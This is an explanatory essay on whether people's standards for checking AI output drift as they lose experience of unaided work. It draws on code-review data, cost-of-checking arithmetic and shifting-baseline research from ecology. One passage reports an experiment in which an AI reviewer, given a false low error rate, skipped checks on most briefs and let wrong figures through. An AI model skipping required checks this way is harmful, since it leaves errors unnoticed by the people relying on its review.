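# How standards for trusting AI output drift as people lose experience of working without AI

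## What a standard of trust is and what counts as drift

A standard of trust is the amount and kind of checking that a person or organisation requires before using an AI output. Suppose a developer at a software company receives a pull request written by an AI tool. A pull request is a proposed edit that somebody has to approve before it joins the company's shared code. She can read every line, run the program to see whether it works, ask a second AI tool to look for faults, or skim the summary and approve. Her standard is whatever checking she requires before she approves the edit. Määttä, Arif and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?*, the plan for an interview study, note that developers tend to avoid the effort of reading code when finishing the task comes first, and that AI tools now let them hand over the evaluation as well as the writing.

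Her situation is now ordinary at some firms. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time about 90% of its pull requests were labeled as AI-written. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share that a person approved without comment stayed at about half. Automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. Reviewers may have become careless without consequences, or they may have stopped making checks that were no longer useful. The figures are consistent with either explanation, or a mixture of both.

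### What reviewers compare the work with

A reviewer judges a change against a reference point, meaning an earlier state or level of performance. A developer who had ten years of experience when AI tools arrived can compare an AI-written change with unaided work (work done without AI assistance), including her own. A developer who started in 2025 may have seen very little unaided work, and may take as normal whatever his colleagues were doing in his first month. People who entered a field in the same period form a cohort, and the cohorts of interest here started before or after AI tools became routine. Ecologists use the term "shifting baseline syndrome" for a related habit, in which people accept a changed state of nature as normal because they have forgotten the earlier conditions or never knew them.

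The choice of reference point can change the answer a good deal. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations and tracks how many comments human reviewers wrote per thousand lines. By June 2026 that rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level on pull requests with traceable AI use, and to 46% on the rest. A manager who set the two groups side by side in June 2026 would see a modest gap, and might well conclude that AI-written code gets nearly as much scrutiny as any other. With the 2024 figures in hand, the same manager would see that both groups had lost more than half. (Some caution is in order. The methods for tracing AI use catch only part of it, so the second group probably includes AI-written code too, and longer changes can thin out the comments per line without anyone reading less carefully.)

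Automation bias is a reviewer's tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence or their own judgement. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) divides it into errors of omission, where someone misses a problem because no alert appeared, and errors of commission, where someone abandons a correct judgement to follow the system's wrong advice. A developer who overlooks a security hole because the AI review tool flagged nothing has made an error of omission.

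Deskilling is losing a skill because a tool now does the work. Never-skilling is failing to acquire the skill because a tool did the work from the start. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, argues that each act of delegation that leads to deskilling may be reasonable, and that the harm comes from their accumulation. It also describes deskilling as the easiest of these failures to see, because earlier assessments show a competence that later ones lack. Never-skilling leaves no such evidence, so the record of a new developer who cannot find a bug unaided shows no decline.

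### When a check pays

A check costs time, and most checks of a decent tool find nothing. One is worth making when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the change contains an error, d is the catch rate (the share of the errors present that the reviewer finds), L is the loss from an error that gets through, over and above the cost of fixing it on the spot, and c is the cost of the check. The left side is the loss that a check prevents on average. Rearranged, checking pays whenever p is above c / (d × L).

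Suppose a missed error costs the company $2,000, the developer finds 60% of errors, and reading a change properly takes $30 of her time. The threshold is 30 / (0.6 × 2,000), or 2.5%. If the tool gets more than one change in forty wrong, she should read its changes.

Rules of this type are much older than AI. The statistician W. Edwards Deming derived one for factories, which says that a factory should inspect either all incoming parts or none, depending on the numbers. Papadakis, who worked through several manufacturing examples, points out that the rule depends on a critical assumption that somebody is continuously monitoring the process with control charts, which are running plots that show when the process has changed. So even a factory that inspects no parts still has to watch the process. Deming's aim was to improve processes until full inspection could end, but in several of the examples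 it was still needed after a long time.

### Three reasons to stop checking

A developer uses a coding tool that gets one change in ten wrong. Checking a change costs $30 and prevents $120 of loss on average, so she checks every change. Then the vendor ships a better model, the true error rate falls to 1%, and the same check prevents only $12 of loss. If independent evidence supports the 1% figure, she should stop checking. That would be a warranted relaxation, a reduction in checking that independent evidence justifies. Errors will still get through, at an average cost of $20 per change, and someone will eventually point to one and say she should have read the code, but reading all of it would have cost more than it saved.

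Now suppose the true rate has fallen only to 5%, but she believes it is 1%. The same sum gives her $12 of prevented loss per check, so she stops checking. Each check would actually have prevented $60 of loss, so every check she skips costs the company a net $30. Her standard of trust has drifted, meaning it has changed in a way that independent evidence about reliability or stakes does not justify.

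The two situations look alike to her. A run of twenty good changes might reasonably impress her, but it happens 82% of the time with a 1% error rate and 36% of the time with a 5% one. In *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, Lijo (2026) calculates how many audits (checks thorough enough to settle whether an output is right) are needed to justify skipping review. The number is roughly three divided by the break-even error rate, and the audits must all be clean and on the same kind of task. For the developer's 2.5% threshold, that means about 120 clean audits in a row. Very few people who say a tool has "never let them down" have checked it this thoroughly.

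Good first impressions are even weaker evidence. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested 72 combinations of task, model and tool set-up on document work from financial services. Of these, 57 produced a completely correct result in at least one demonstration run, but only 32 met Ahuja's stricter bar for real use, which included 99% accuracy across every case and repeat.

Lijo also ran an experiment that isolates the effect of a mistaken belief, though the reviewer was an AI model. The model checked short financial briefs for wrong figures. Its instructions counted a full check as 27 minutes and an escaped error as 600 minutes, so checking everything saved time overall if the error rate was above 4.5% (27/600). The true rate was 30%. When Lijo told the reviewer this, it checked every time and no wrong figure got through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29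 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Per brief, the false belief saved 21 minutes of checking but added 135 minutes of expected trouble later. The reviewer fixed the error whenever it looked at a line that exposed it, so the failure came entirely from not looking. The experiment shows that a mistaken belief is enough to produce this failure without any loss of ability, but one model with these time values written into its instructions can't show how far people behave this way.

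The developer can also be right about the error rate and still check less than she used to, because she has become worse at checking. Suppose the true rate is 5%, she knows this, and her catch rate falls from 0.6 to 0.2. The threshold rises to 30 / (0.2 × 2,000), or 7.5%. A check now prevents $20 of loss and costs $30, so she is right to stop. But the company pays more than it did before. When she caught 60% of errors, each change cost it $70, made up of $30 for the check and $40 for the errors she missed. With no check it pays $100, and if she kept checking at her present skill it would pay $110. Neither the tool nor the stakes have changed, so this counts as drift even though her arithmetic is sound. Telling her the true error rate will not reverse it, because she already knows the rate. She would have to regain her skill, or the company would have to find another reviewer.

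The problem gets worse if she estimates the tool's error rate from the errors she finds, as most people would. If she catches 20% of errors, a tool that errs in 5% of changes appears to err in 1%. Her loss of skill then also leads her to underestimate how often the tool errs.

The catch rate could fall because reviewers lose skill. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that reviewers stay competent through practice, and that a more capable system takes over more of that practice. It is an opinion piece, and how much skill reviewers lose would have to be measured. The catch rate could also fall without any loss of skill. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output where errors are very costly, points out that human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often. A better tool makes errors rarer, so it may lower both the error rate p and the catch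 rate d, and a reviewer who stops finding errors has some trouble telling which has fallen.

The cost of checking can rise too. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the load per reviewer roughly doubled, and an hour spent on one change leaves less time for others. If c goes from $30 to $60, the developer's threshold goes from 2.5% to 5%. A company may choose to accept more errors in exchange for speed, but that is different from finding out that the tool needs less checking.

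### What the example leaves out

This example is only an illustration, and its least realistic assumption is that every error costs $2,000. A misspelt label costs almost nothing, while a flaw that exposes customer records might cost $500,000. If one change in a thousand contained a flaw like that and a reviewer caught 60% of them, a check would prevent $300 of loss on average, and would easily be worth its cost even if the overall error rate were far below 2.5%. A fall in the average error rate is therefore a poor reason to drop checks unless the rare, expensive errors have also become less frequent.

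Checking also comes in degrees. In Lijo's mathematical model, a reviewer searches a draft for a fault and can stop at any time. The best amount of searching shrinks with the logarithm of the error rate, so each tenfold drop in the error rate takes the same number of minutes off the check. For a reviewer with accurate beliefs, the share of all drafts that go out with an error stays the same as the tool improves, because there are fewer errors to find but the reviewer spends less time looking and misses a larger share of them. This holds until the tool is so good that checking is no longer worthwhile. When the error rate is well above that point, believing it is a tenth of its true value causes nearly five times as much loss as believing it is ten times its true value.

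Relaxing a standard can also be justified when the tool has not become more accurate. Ahuja found that when a tool gave no indication of its confidence, a reviewer had to inspect 100% of its output because there was no basis for choosing what to skip. When the tool had to cite its sources and state its confidence in each item, the share fell to 49%, and the remaining errors stayed within a 1% tolerance in 17 of 20 set-ups. The tool was no more accurate, but the reviewer could better judge which items to check.

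### What the evidence has to answer

AI tools have become much better. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest tests of public models by the evaluation group METR. METR rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they took human testers. In METR's original results, that length doubled every four months. The update adds much longer tasks, and according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models are weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. The same tool's work may therefore need only a glance when a test can confirm a fix, but a full review when a change depends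 on a design decision.

AI tools are improving so fast that a developer who checked their output as much in late 2026 as in early 2024 would probably be wasting some of her time. Less checking is therefore not in itself evidence that standards have eroded. Automation researchers faced the same difficulty earlier. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* starts from the premise that one must work out how much an ideal operator would monitor an automated system before calling a real operator complacent. Comparing its model with data from earlier flight-simulation experiments showed that people with constantly reliable automation monitored inefficiently but improved over time, which does not fit the usual explanation that they had grown complacent.

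The evidence on AI has to show whether checking has fallen, whether the fall is justified, and whether it differs by cohort. Review records can answer the first question fairly well if they go back far enough. The second requires the true error rate and the catch rate, which review records do not contain. The rate of reversals stayed flat at the company that He and colleagues studied, which is some evidence against overtrust, since overtrust should raise it. But a reversal happens only after someone notices a fault, and people who have stopped reading the code may notice fewer.

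The cohort comparison helps to identify why people check less. A long queue or a better tool gives everyone a reason to check less, regardless of when they started. If the cause is having no memory of working without AI, people who started after AI tools became routine should demand less checking than those who started before, given the same output, workload and information about the error rate.

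## Shifting baselines in ecology and the test for them

For thirty years, ecologists have asked whether people who arrive later accept a more depleted environment as normal. They have a big advantage over anyone who studies software reviewers because they often have long-running counts of birds or fish, which they can compare with what people remember. Those comparisons support the idea less firmly than its popularity suggests.

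### Fisheries scientists and Houston children

The fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly coined the phrase "shifting baseline syndrome" in his 1995 essay *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*. According to Hanazaki, Herbst and colleagues (2013), in *Evidence of the shifting baseline syndrome in ethnobotanical research*, Pauly noticed that each generation of fisheries scientists took the fish they saw at the start of their careers as the baseline and judged later changes against it.

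Suppose a fish stock shrinks by 30% during each of three successive careers. Each generation reports a loss of 30%, which sounds serious but manageable, yet the stock ends up at 34% of its original size. Each generation reads its own data correctly, and its only mistake is to measure the loss from the stock size it started with instead of the original size.

In the same year, *Environmental Views and Values of Children in an Inner-City Black Community* (Kahn and Friedman, 1995) reported interviews with 72 first-, third- and fifth-graders from a poor part of Houston. Most of them thought that polluting a waterway was morally wrong. Kahn (2015) recalls in *Environmental Amnesia* that two-thirds of them said they knew about air and water pollution, and could often explain it well, but only one-third thought Houston had any. This surprised Kahn because Houston is one of the most polluted cities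 in the United States, and on many days people there can smell the oil refineries.

Kahn's explanation is that people recognise pollution by comparing a dirty place with a cleaner one, and these children had little experience of cleaner places. That is plausible, but the interviews can't establish it without a comparison group of Houston children who had also spent time somewhere cleaner. The youngest children were in first grade, and some may not have connected a word they had learned with the air outside. Still, a child who can define pollution but doesn't notice it at home suggests that knowing what a fault is may not be enough to recognise one.

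The two ideas differ in how hard the problem should be to fix. In *Reflections on: The Importance of Children Interacting with Big Nature*, Kahn argues that historical records can correct people's sense of normal in Pauly's version, but that one formed in early childhood is harder to change. Pauly's scientists learned their baseline as adults, at work, so they are the closer parallel to people who check AI output.

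### Papworth's test

For years, researchers mostly inferred shifting baselines from interviews in which older people described a richer past. In 2009 the conservation scientist Sarah Papworth and three colleagues proposed a stricter test in *Evidence for Shifting Baseline Syndrome in conservation*. It requires that the environment has changed and that the change people perceive is consistent with biological data, according to *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* (Jones, Turvey and colleagues, 2020), which applied the test to British birds.

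The test covers two kinds of forgetting. In generational amnesia, newcomers never learn what earlier conditions were, so perceptions of the change differ with age or experience. In personal amnesia, people who lived through a change come to believe that things were always as they are now. People count as having either kind only if they are right about the present, because someone who is wrong about both the past and the present may just know little about birds.

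Suppose researchers ask the residents of a village how many pairs of starlings it has now and how many it had twenty years ago. They also have reliable counts for both dates. The main outcomes are these:

| Count then | Count now | What residents say | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | Everyone says 100 then and 40 now | Accurate perception of change |
| 100 | 40 | Older residents say 100 then and 40 now; younger ones say 40 for both | Generational amnesia |
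| 100 | 40 | People who were there throughout say 40 for both | Personal amnesia |
| 100 | 40 | People say 100 for both | Change blindness |
| 40 | 40 | People say 100 then and 40 now | Memory illusion |
| 40 | 40 | People say 40 for both | Accurate static perception |

People with personal amnesia and people with change blindness will both tell an interviewer that nothing has changed, but for reasons that are in a sense opposite. A person with personal amnesia has forgotten past conditions and assumes they were like today's, while a person with change blindness remembers them and thinks they still hold.

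The test needs the counts because interviews alone can't show whose account is wrong. A 70-year-old might say there used to be 100 pairs, while a 25-year-old says there have always been 40. If the old count was 100, the younger resident has generational amnesia. If it was 40, the older resident has a memory illusion, meaning that he recalls a better past that independent records do not support. A researcher who simply assumes the older resident is right is assuming the amnesia that the test is meant to detect.

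### Why an age gap is not enough

One of the best-known studies in the field has this weakness. In 2005 Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues published interviews with 108 fishers from three generations in the Gulf of California. The oldest fishers named about five times as many species in decline as the youngest did, and about four times as many depleted fishing sites. Researchers often cite this result as evidence of the syndrome.

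Jones and colleagues object that the Gulf study mainly shows that the fishers' experience differed with age, because it didn't statistically compare the interviews with matching biological data. Someone who has fished for fifty years has had time to see many species decline, while someone who started three years ago has seen few declines and may be describing his own time at sea accurately if he names few. The older fishers may also have exaggerated. The Gulf's fish may well have declined as much as they said, but the interviews alone can't establish that. To pass Papworth's test, the researchers would have needed records of the same species at the same sites, going back as far as the oldest fishers' memories. Asking everyone about the same past date would also have helped.

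Whole literatures can rely on the weaker standard. Hanazaki and colleagues reviewed 84 studies that compared older and younger people's knowledge of local plants, and found evidence of a shifting baseline in 54% of them. They counted a study as evidence if it found that younger people knew less and if a local resident or researcher mentioned that a plant or other resource was declining. These mentions were usually anecdotal. The reviewers also point out that older people may know more because they have had more time to learn.

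This objection applies to most comparisons between veterans and newcomers. A 60-year-old herbalist may know more plants than a 20-year-old because the plants have become scarce, or because she has forty more years of practice. If practice explains the whole difference, the 20-year-old will know as many plants by age 60.

### Comparing memories with bird counts

Papworth and her colleagues tried their test in Cherry Burton, a village in Yorkshire. Imperial College London's *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge* (2009) describes how they asked 50 residents to name the village's three most common birds in 2006 and twenty years earlier. The correct answers were wood pigeon, blackbird and starling for 2006, and wood pigeon, feral pigeon and starling for the earlier date. Older and younger residents were equally accurate about 2006, but older residents were more accurate about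 the earlier date. Generational amnesia predicts this pattern, and the equal accuracy for 2006 makes it harder to argue that older residents just knew more about birds.

The researchers also asked whether four familiar species had increased or declined. House sparrows and starlings had declined, while wood pigeons and blue tits had increased. Older residents judged the direction of change more accurately for every species except the blue tit. The wood pigeon result shows that nostalgia alone doesn't explain why they did better, because someone who feels that there used to be more of everything would be right about sparrows and starlings but wrong about wood pigeons.

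The study also suggested that personal amnesia was common. About 36% of residents named the same three birds for both dates, and people who saw no change were more likely to name the birds of 2006 than those of twenty years earlier. But the two correct lists differ by only one bird, so a resident who gave the correct 2006 list twice would have been two-thirds right about the past. A sensible person could easily miss blackbirds becoming more common than feral pigeons. The sample was also small, with fifty people from one village. Jones and colleagues add that the bird records covered only a short period, which reduced the study's statistical power and the number of other influences it could examine.

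In their own, much larger study, they surveyed 330 people in southeast England about ten bird species, including the house sparrow, wren and cuckoo. Each person ranked the species they recognised from most to least abundant, once for the present and once for the year they turned 18. They then compared each ranking with one based on census data for that person's county and the same year, drawn from records covering 1966 to 2017. They measured the match with a correlation coefficient, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

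Age made no difference to how well people ranked the present. For the past, the coefficient rose by 0.007 with each year of age, which implies a gap of about 0.28 between people forty years apart in age. Older respondents also had a harder task, because they were recalling a more distant year and bird populations had changed more since then.

This is the best evidence for generational amnesia among the studies that used counts, but the younger respondents did worse at remembering a recent part of their own lives. The survey asked everyone about the year they turned 18, so a 25-year-old had to recall birds from seven years earlier and a 65-year-old from forty-seven. Generational amnesia, taken literally, is ignorance of what came before one's own time, which the survey did not ask younger people about. Jones and colleagues suggest that younger generations may have had less contact with nature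 as children, which would be a different problem from having started with a lower baseline. They also note that later experience may have had more time to reinforce older memories.

Two other results from the survey fit the theory less well. When asked whether each species had increased, declined or stayed the same since they were 18, older people were no more accurate than younger ones. Personal amnesia was also very rare. The researchers counted it only when someone gave the same ranking twice and that ranking matched the current census exactly. Of 199 people who had lived in the region at both dates and had experienced some change, 37 gave the same ranking twice, but only four met the full criterion. That is 2% of the 199, compared with the 36% who gave the same answer twice in Cherry Burton. Most of the gap probably reflects the measures, because naming the same three birds twice is much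 easier than ranking up to ten species in perfect agreement with a census, which is hard even for someone who knows them well. Neither figure is a good estimate of how common personal amnesia is.

A German study found contrary evidence. Munteanu, Sousa-Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Species changes are being misperceived*, asked 311 people how ten bird species and eight kinds of tree in the Black Forest had changed since the respondents were 18. People were wrong in 66% of cases, and age explained almost none of the error. Respondents between 30 and 50 were very slightly more accurate than others, and those over 60 were very slightly more likely to miss a change. The species people were asked about mattered far more.

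The 66% figure needs some care because respondents chose from five answers, from "strong decline" to "strong increase", and anyone who saw a decline but misjudged its size counted as wrong. The bird data were also rough. They came mostly from lists of threatened species for the whole state of Baden-Württemberg, which rely partly on expert opinion, and the researchers filled in the years between estimates with straight lines. Some people whose answers were wrong for the state may have been right about their own valley. Munteanu and colleagues also use "change blindness" for any real change that a person fails to perceive, so their 29% of change-blind answers would include cases that Papworth would call personal amnesia. These problems don't explain the lack of an age effect, because rough data should have affected young and old respondents alike unless the records were worse for earlier decades.

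Jones's doctoral thesis, *The role of shifting baseline syndrome in conservation* (2021), which includes the British survey, offers one reason why studies might miss a real age effect. If the people in a sample have all lived through similar amounts of change, their ages will make little difference to their answers. Comparing British and Finnish data, Jones estimated that a sample with this restricted range might need to be up to 45% larger to have the same chance of finding a relationship. Any study of a change only a few years old, including the spread of AI tools, would face the same difficulty.

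### From a lower baseline to a lower standard

Pauly worried that people with a poor idea of the past would also demand less in the present. This doesn't necessarily follow, and Jones and colleagues tested it by asking people how much conservation attention each species needed, on a scale from 0 to 5. For the house sparrow, the odds of giving a higher score rose by 3.6% with each additional year of age, which compounds to nearly three times the odds over thirty years. The tree pipit showed a similar effect, at 3.1% a year. The cuckoo, which had declined more than the house sparrow, showed no such effect.

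Older respondents may have wanted more protection for sparrows because they were keener on protecting birds in general, rather than because they remembered more sparrows. A similar age pattern appeared for the blue tit and the goldfinch, and memories of greater numbers can't explain it there because both species had become more common. The sample also came largely through conservation charities, bird groups and academic contacts, so the results are a poor guide to how people with no interest in birds would answer. In a separate survey of people who manage and monitor birds on nature reserves, Jones found no significant effect of experience on the targets they favoured.

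So the evidence for the second step, from a lower baseline to a lower standard, is weaker than the evidence for the first. To show that newcomers accept less, researchers have to measure what newcomers accept rather than infer it from what they remember.

### What 73 studies add up to

*Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) provides the broadest evidence. It covers 73 studies from 30 countries that compared the perceptions of people of different ages or levels of experience. Four studies measured two kinds of perception, for a total of 77 measures. Most participants were farmers, fishers and others who worked directly with the resource in question, so they had practical reasons to notice any decline.

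The studies were too different for Soga and Gaston to average their results, so they used vote counting. They grouped measures by whether older or younger people held the higher baseline, regardless of the size or statistical significance of the difference. If a measure had several results, such as one for each species, more than 70% of them had to point the same way. Otherwise, they classed the measure as unclear or conflicting.

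Older people held higher baselines in 55 measures and younger people in 9, while 13 were unclear. Soga and Gaston excluded the unclear measures, so older people held the higher baseline in 85.9% of the remaining 64. Their sign test showed that a split this lopsided would occur less than once in a thousand times if each result were a fair coin toss. Even with the unclear measures included, older people held the higher baseline in 71% of cases.

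The 85.9% is a vote count, so it doesn't show what share of young people have a shifted baseline or how large the average gap is. It gives a survey of a few dozen people the same weight as a survey of thousands, and a trivial difference the same weight as a huge one. The gaps that individual studies reported varied enormously. In Italy, the youngest fishers regarded over 80% fewer seabed species as depleted than the oldest did, while other studies found almost no difference between generations.

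The results also varied by subject. Among measures with a clear direction, older people held higher baselines in 22 of 23 for the depletion of natural resources, mainly fish, and in 24 of 31 for climate change. Resource depletion had no unclear results, but climate change had 11, and counting them lowers its figure to 24 of 42, or 57%.

Part of this may be real. Fish stocks have fallen steeply in many places, and farmers whose crops depend on rain may notice changes in the weather at any age. But Soga and Gaston also suspect publication bias. The idea began in fisheries research, so researchers there often set out specifically to look for differences by age or experience, and studies that found none may have gone unpublished. If so, the climate figure is probably closer to what an unbiased literature would show.

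Papworth's test would also be hard to apply to most of the 73 studies, because few had detailed records of past conditions. Without those records, Soga and Gaston could not tell how much of the age gap came from memory illusion. They think the effect was probably small, because nearly all the studies took place where the environment really was getting worse. That is a fair reason to doubt that older people invented the decline, but they could still have exaggerated it.

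All of the studies also surveyed people at a single point in time, so they can't separate the effect of being born earlier from the effect of having lived longer. Perhaps today's 25-year-olds will never know what today's 65-year-olds know. Or perhaps each generation starts out ignorant and learns over the next forty years, in which case young people will always score lower and the population's baseline won't move. To tell these apart, researchers would have to follow the same people over time, or repeat the survey years later with a new group of 25-year-olds. Soga and Gaston found no study that had followed people's baselines over time, which is a remarkable gap after thirty years of research.

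### When conditions improve

Shifting baseline syndrome can, in principle, also occur when conditions improve. If a species recovers, people who grow up after the recovery may take its abundance as normal and never learn that it was once scarce. Their baseline will be higher than their elders'. They might object to a small decline that an older person would accept, or they might see no need for the measures that brought the species back.

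Few studies have looked for upward shifts in baselines. Soga and Gaston note that younger people held higher baselines in 9 measures, but most of these differences were not statistically significant. They could not tell whether upward shifts are rare or whether researchers have neglected to study and publish them. Results from Cherry Burton hint that such shifts happen. Wood pigeons had become more common there, and older residents were better at recognising the increase, which suggests that some younger residents thought the larger number was normal.

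Respondents to the Black Forest survey were significantly less accurate about species that had increased than about species that had declined, and more often missed the change altogether. Some of the increases were large. Red kites in Baden-Württemberg had increased about nineteenfold since the 1960s, and blackbirds had more than tripled. Munteanu and colleagues suggest that losses attract more attention than gains, and that news coverage and conservation campaigns add to this by focusing on declines. People of all ages missed the increases, so the result is evidence that improvement goes unnoticed, but not that the young have a higher baseline than the old.

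Upward shifts complicate any comparison with AI, because the tools have improved while people have often checked them less. A developer who started in 2025 never used the bad early versions, so she might expect better code from an AI tool than a veteran does, yet still think a quick skim is a normal review. Her baseline would have shifted up for the tool and down for checking. A survey that covered only whether she had "high standards" would not detect either shift.

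## How recent experience resets a person's sense of normal

To study how a person's baseline shifts, psychologists have changed what people see and measured how their judgements change. These experiments give more direct evidence than the surveys about birds and fish, which compare different people's baselines at one moment. The experiments support several different processes, and not all of them would lead a reviewer of AI output to check less.

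### Anchoring

An anchor is an initial value that pulls later estimates towards it. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes the best-known demonstration. Participants watched a wheel of fortune produce a number between 0 and 100, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage by moving up or down from it. The median estimate was 25 among people whose wheel stopped at 10, and 45 among those whose wheel stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

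People can also create their own anchors. In a study by Tversky and Kahneman, high-school students had five seconds to estimate a product written on a blackboard. Those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had probably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted that result far too little.

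A developer might do something similar when she reads the first three files of a long change, finds them clean and guesses from them how good the other twenty are. Her estimates might also start from her team's habits. If a manager asks two developers how long a proper review should take, the one whose colleagues spend ten minutes may say fifteen minutes, and the one whose colleagues spend an hour may say forty-five.

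Anchoring probably affects people most when they have little other evidence. Few people know the membership of the United Nations by heart, but a developer with years of her own review records has better evidence than the last number she heard. The experiment also measured estimates right after the spin, so it can't show how long the effect lasts.

### When the AI answers first

With an AI tool, the starting value is often a complete answer, which people may see before they have formed their own. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this with 3,132 participants. Each participant got six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always suspend judgement by leaving the answer blank or saying they didn't know. The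 researchers chose details that their AI model almost always got wrong, so that nobody could defend copying its answers as sensible delegation to a reliable tool.

The last of the five experiments had 853 participants. Some saw the AI's answer automatically, while others had no AI. Some people in each group also earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for suspending judgement. The results below give the shares of correct answers and suspended judgements, and the remainder are wrong answers.

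| Condition | Suspended judgement | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| AI answer shown, no money at stake | 1% | 7% | 92% |
| No AI, money at stake | 39% | 27% | 34% |
| AI answer shown, money at stake | 7% | 14% | 79% |

The share of correct answers fell from 27% to 7%, so many people must have given up an answer that they knew or could have worked out and accepted the AI's instead. They also felt surer of themselves. In an earlier experiment in the series, which let people choose whether to consult the AI, average confidence when no money was at stake was 29.6 out of 100 for people without AI and 75.9 for people with access to it.

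Money doubled the share of correct answers among people who saw the AI's answer but had no effect among people without AI, so it probably worked by making people more willing to override the advice. When people could choose whether to ask the AI, money also made them ask slightly less often. But they still suspended judgement far less than people without AI, which led to larger losses. Under the payment rule, people who saw the AI's answers would have lost about 39 cents each over the six questions, compared with about 4 cents for people without AI.

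Some of the drop from 35% to 1% may reflect haste, because Marcoccia and colleagues counted blank answers and random typing as suspended judgement. For someone hurrying through a survey that pays 30 pence, the quickest option is to type nothing when there is no AI and to copy its answer when there is one. The experiments also leave open what happens when the AI is usually right, when people would have good reason to say "I don't know" less often. And because the comparison group had no AI, the experiments can't show whether people would keep their own judgement if they answered before seeing the AI's answer. Employers would most want that comparison before deciding when to show reviewers the AI's answer.

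People sometimes give AI too little weight. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which participants responded too little to AI predictions, largely because they were overconfident in their own information. But they also put in less effort when the AI was confident. A reviewer could therefore think poorly of an AI tool and still check less because of it.

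### How many years count as normal

Those experiments measured judgements within a single task. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, studied change over years using 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted the posts about weather in each county each week. They then compared that week's temperature, and the temperature in the same week of each of the previous 15 years, with the county's 1981–1990 average for that week. A run of cold years should reduce comment on an unusually cold week if people judge the weather by recent experience, but not if they judge it by the distant past.

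Recent experience won easily. In the coldest quarter of the data, unusually cold weeks attracted extra posts at first, but not once a county had experienced similar cold for more than five years in a row. Comment on hot, humid weather faded even faster, although the estimates were less precise. Moore and colleagues used the results for cold weather to describe the temperature that people treat as normal in year y as a weighted average of earlier years:

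B(y) = w₂T(y−2) + w₃T(y−3) + … + w₈T(y−8)

Here T is the temperature for the same place and time of year, and the weights w add to 1. Years two to four had the largest weights. A baseline that moves this quickly can hide a large change. The researchers applied this baseline to 40 simulations of the climate under high emissions, in which the United States becomes much hotter over the century. Even so, an average of 26% of years were cooler than the moving baseline.

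The researchers tested whether people had stopped commenting on the weather because it no longer bothered them. They measured the mood of posts that didn't mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made these posts more negative, and the effect had not faded after five to ten years of exposure, so the weather still bothered people after they stopped commenting on it.

This is a good model for telling drift from a justified relaxation of standards, because it measures surprise and harm separately. A company could track how often reviewers object to missing tests and how much trouble missing tests cause. If both fall, reviewers may have good reason to object less, but if only the objections fall, reviewers have just become used to missing tests.

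The time scale is harder to apply to trust in AI output. The number of posts reflects what people think is worth mentioning, which is not quite the same as what they consider normal. The study followed counties rather than individuals, and news coverage may have influenced what people posted. People also experience the last week of March only once a year, while a developer may review dozens of changes a week, so her sense of normal could shift much faster.

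If the window of two to eight years did apply to her, though, then in December 2026 she would still be judging by her experience from 2018 to 2024, when most of the code she saw was probably written without AI. By 2034 she would be judging by 2026 to 2032, and if she had used AI throughout that period, her baseline would include no unaided work. A colleague who started in 2025 would have the same baseline by then. So if recent experience dominates, any gap between cohorts should be temporary, because personal amnesia would eventually give veterans the same baseline as newcomers.

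### Rare errors are easier to miss

Better AI tools make errors rarer. Two bodies of research seem to reach opposite conclusions about how people respond when the thing they are looking for becomes rare.

In visual search, people look for a target among other objects, such as a knife in an X-ray of a suitcase. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. When at most one display in ten contains a target, untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

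Players of a baggage-screening game looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They spotted these 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The underlying paper, *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), found that detection rose with the logarithm of an item's frequency.

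Suppose a code reviewer had the same catch rates. If her AI tool gets 2% of changes wrong, then 10,000 changes contain 200 errors, and she misses 16. With a better tool that gets 0.1% wrong, there are only 10 errors, but she misses about 7 of them. Her company is still better off, but a twentyfold improvement in the tool has only roughly halved the number of errors that get through.

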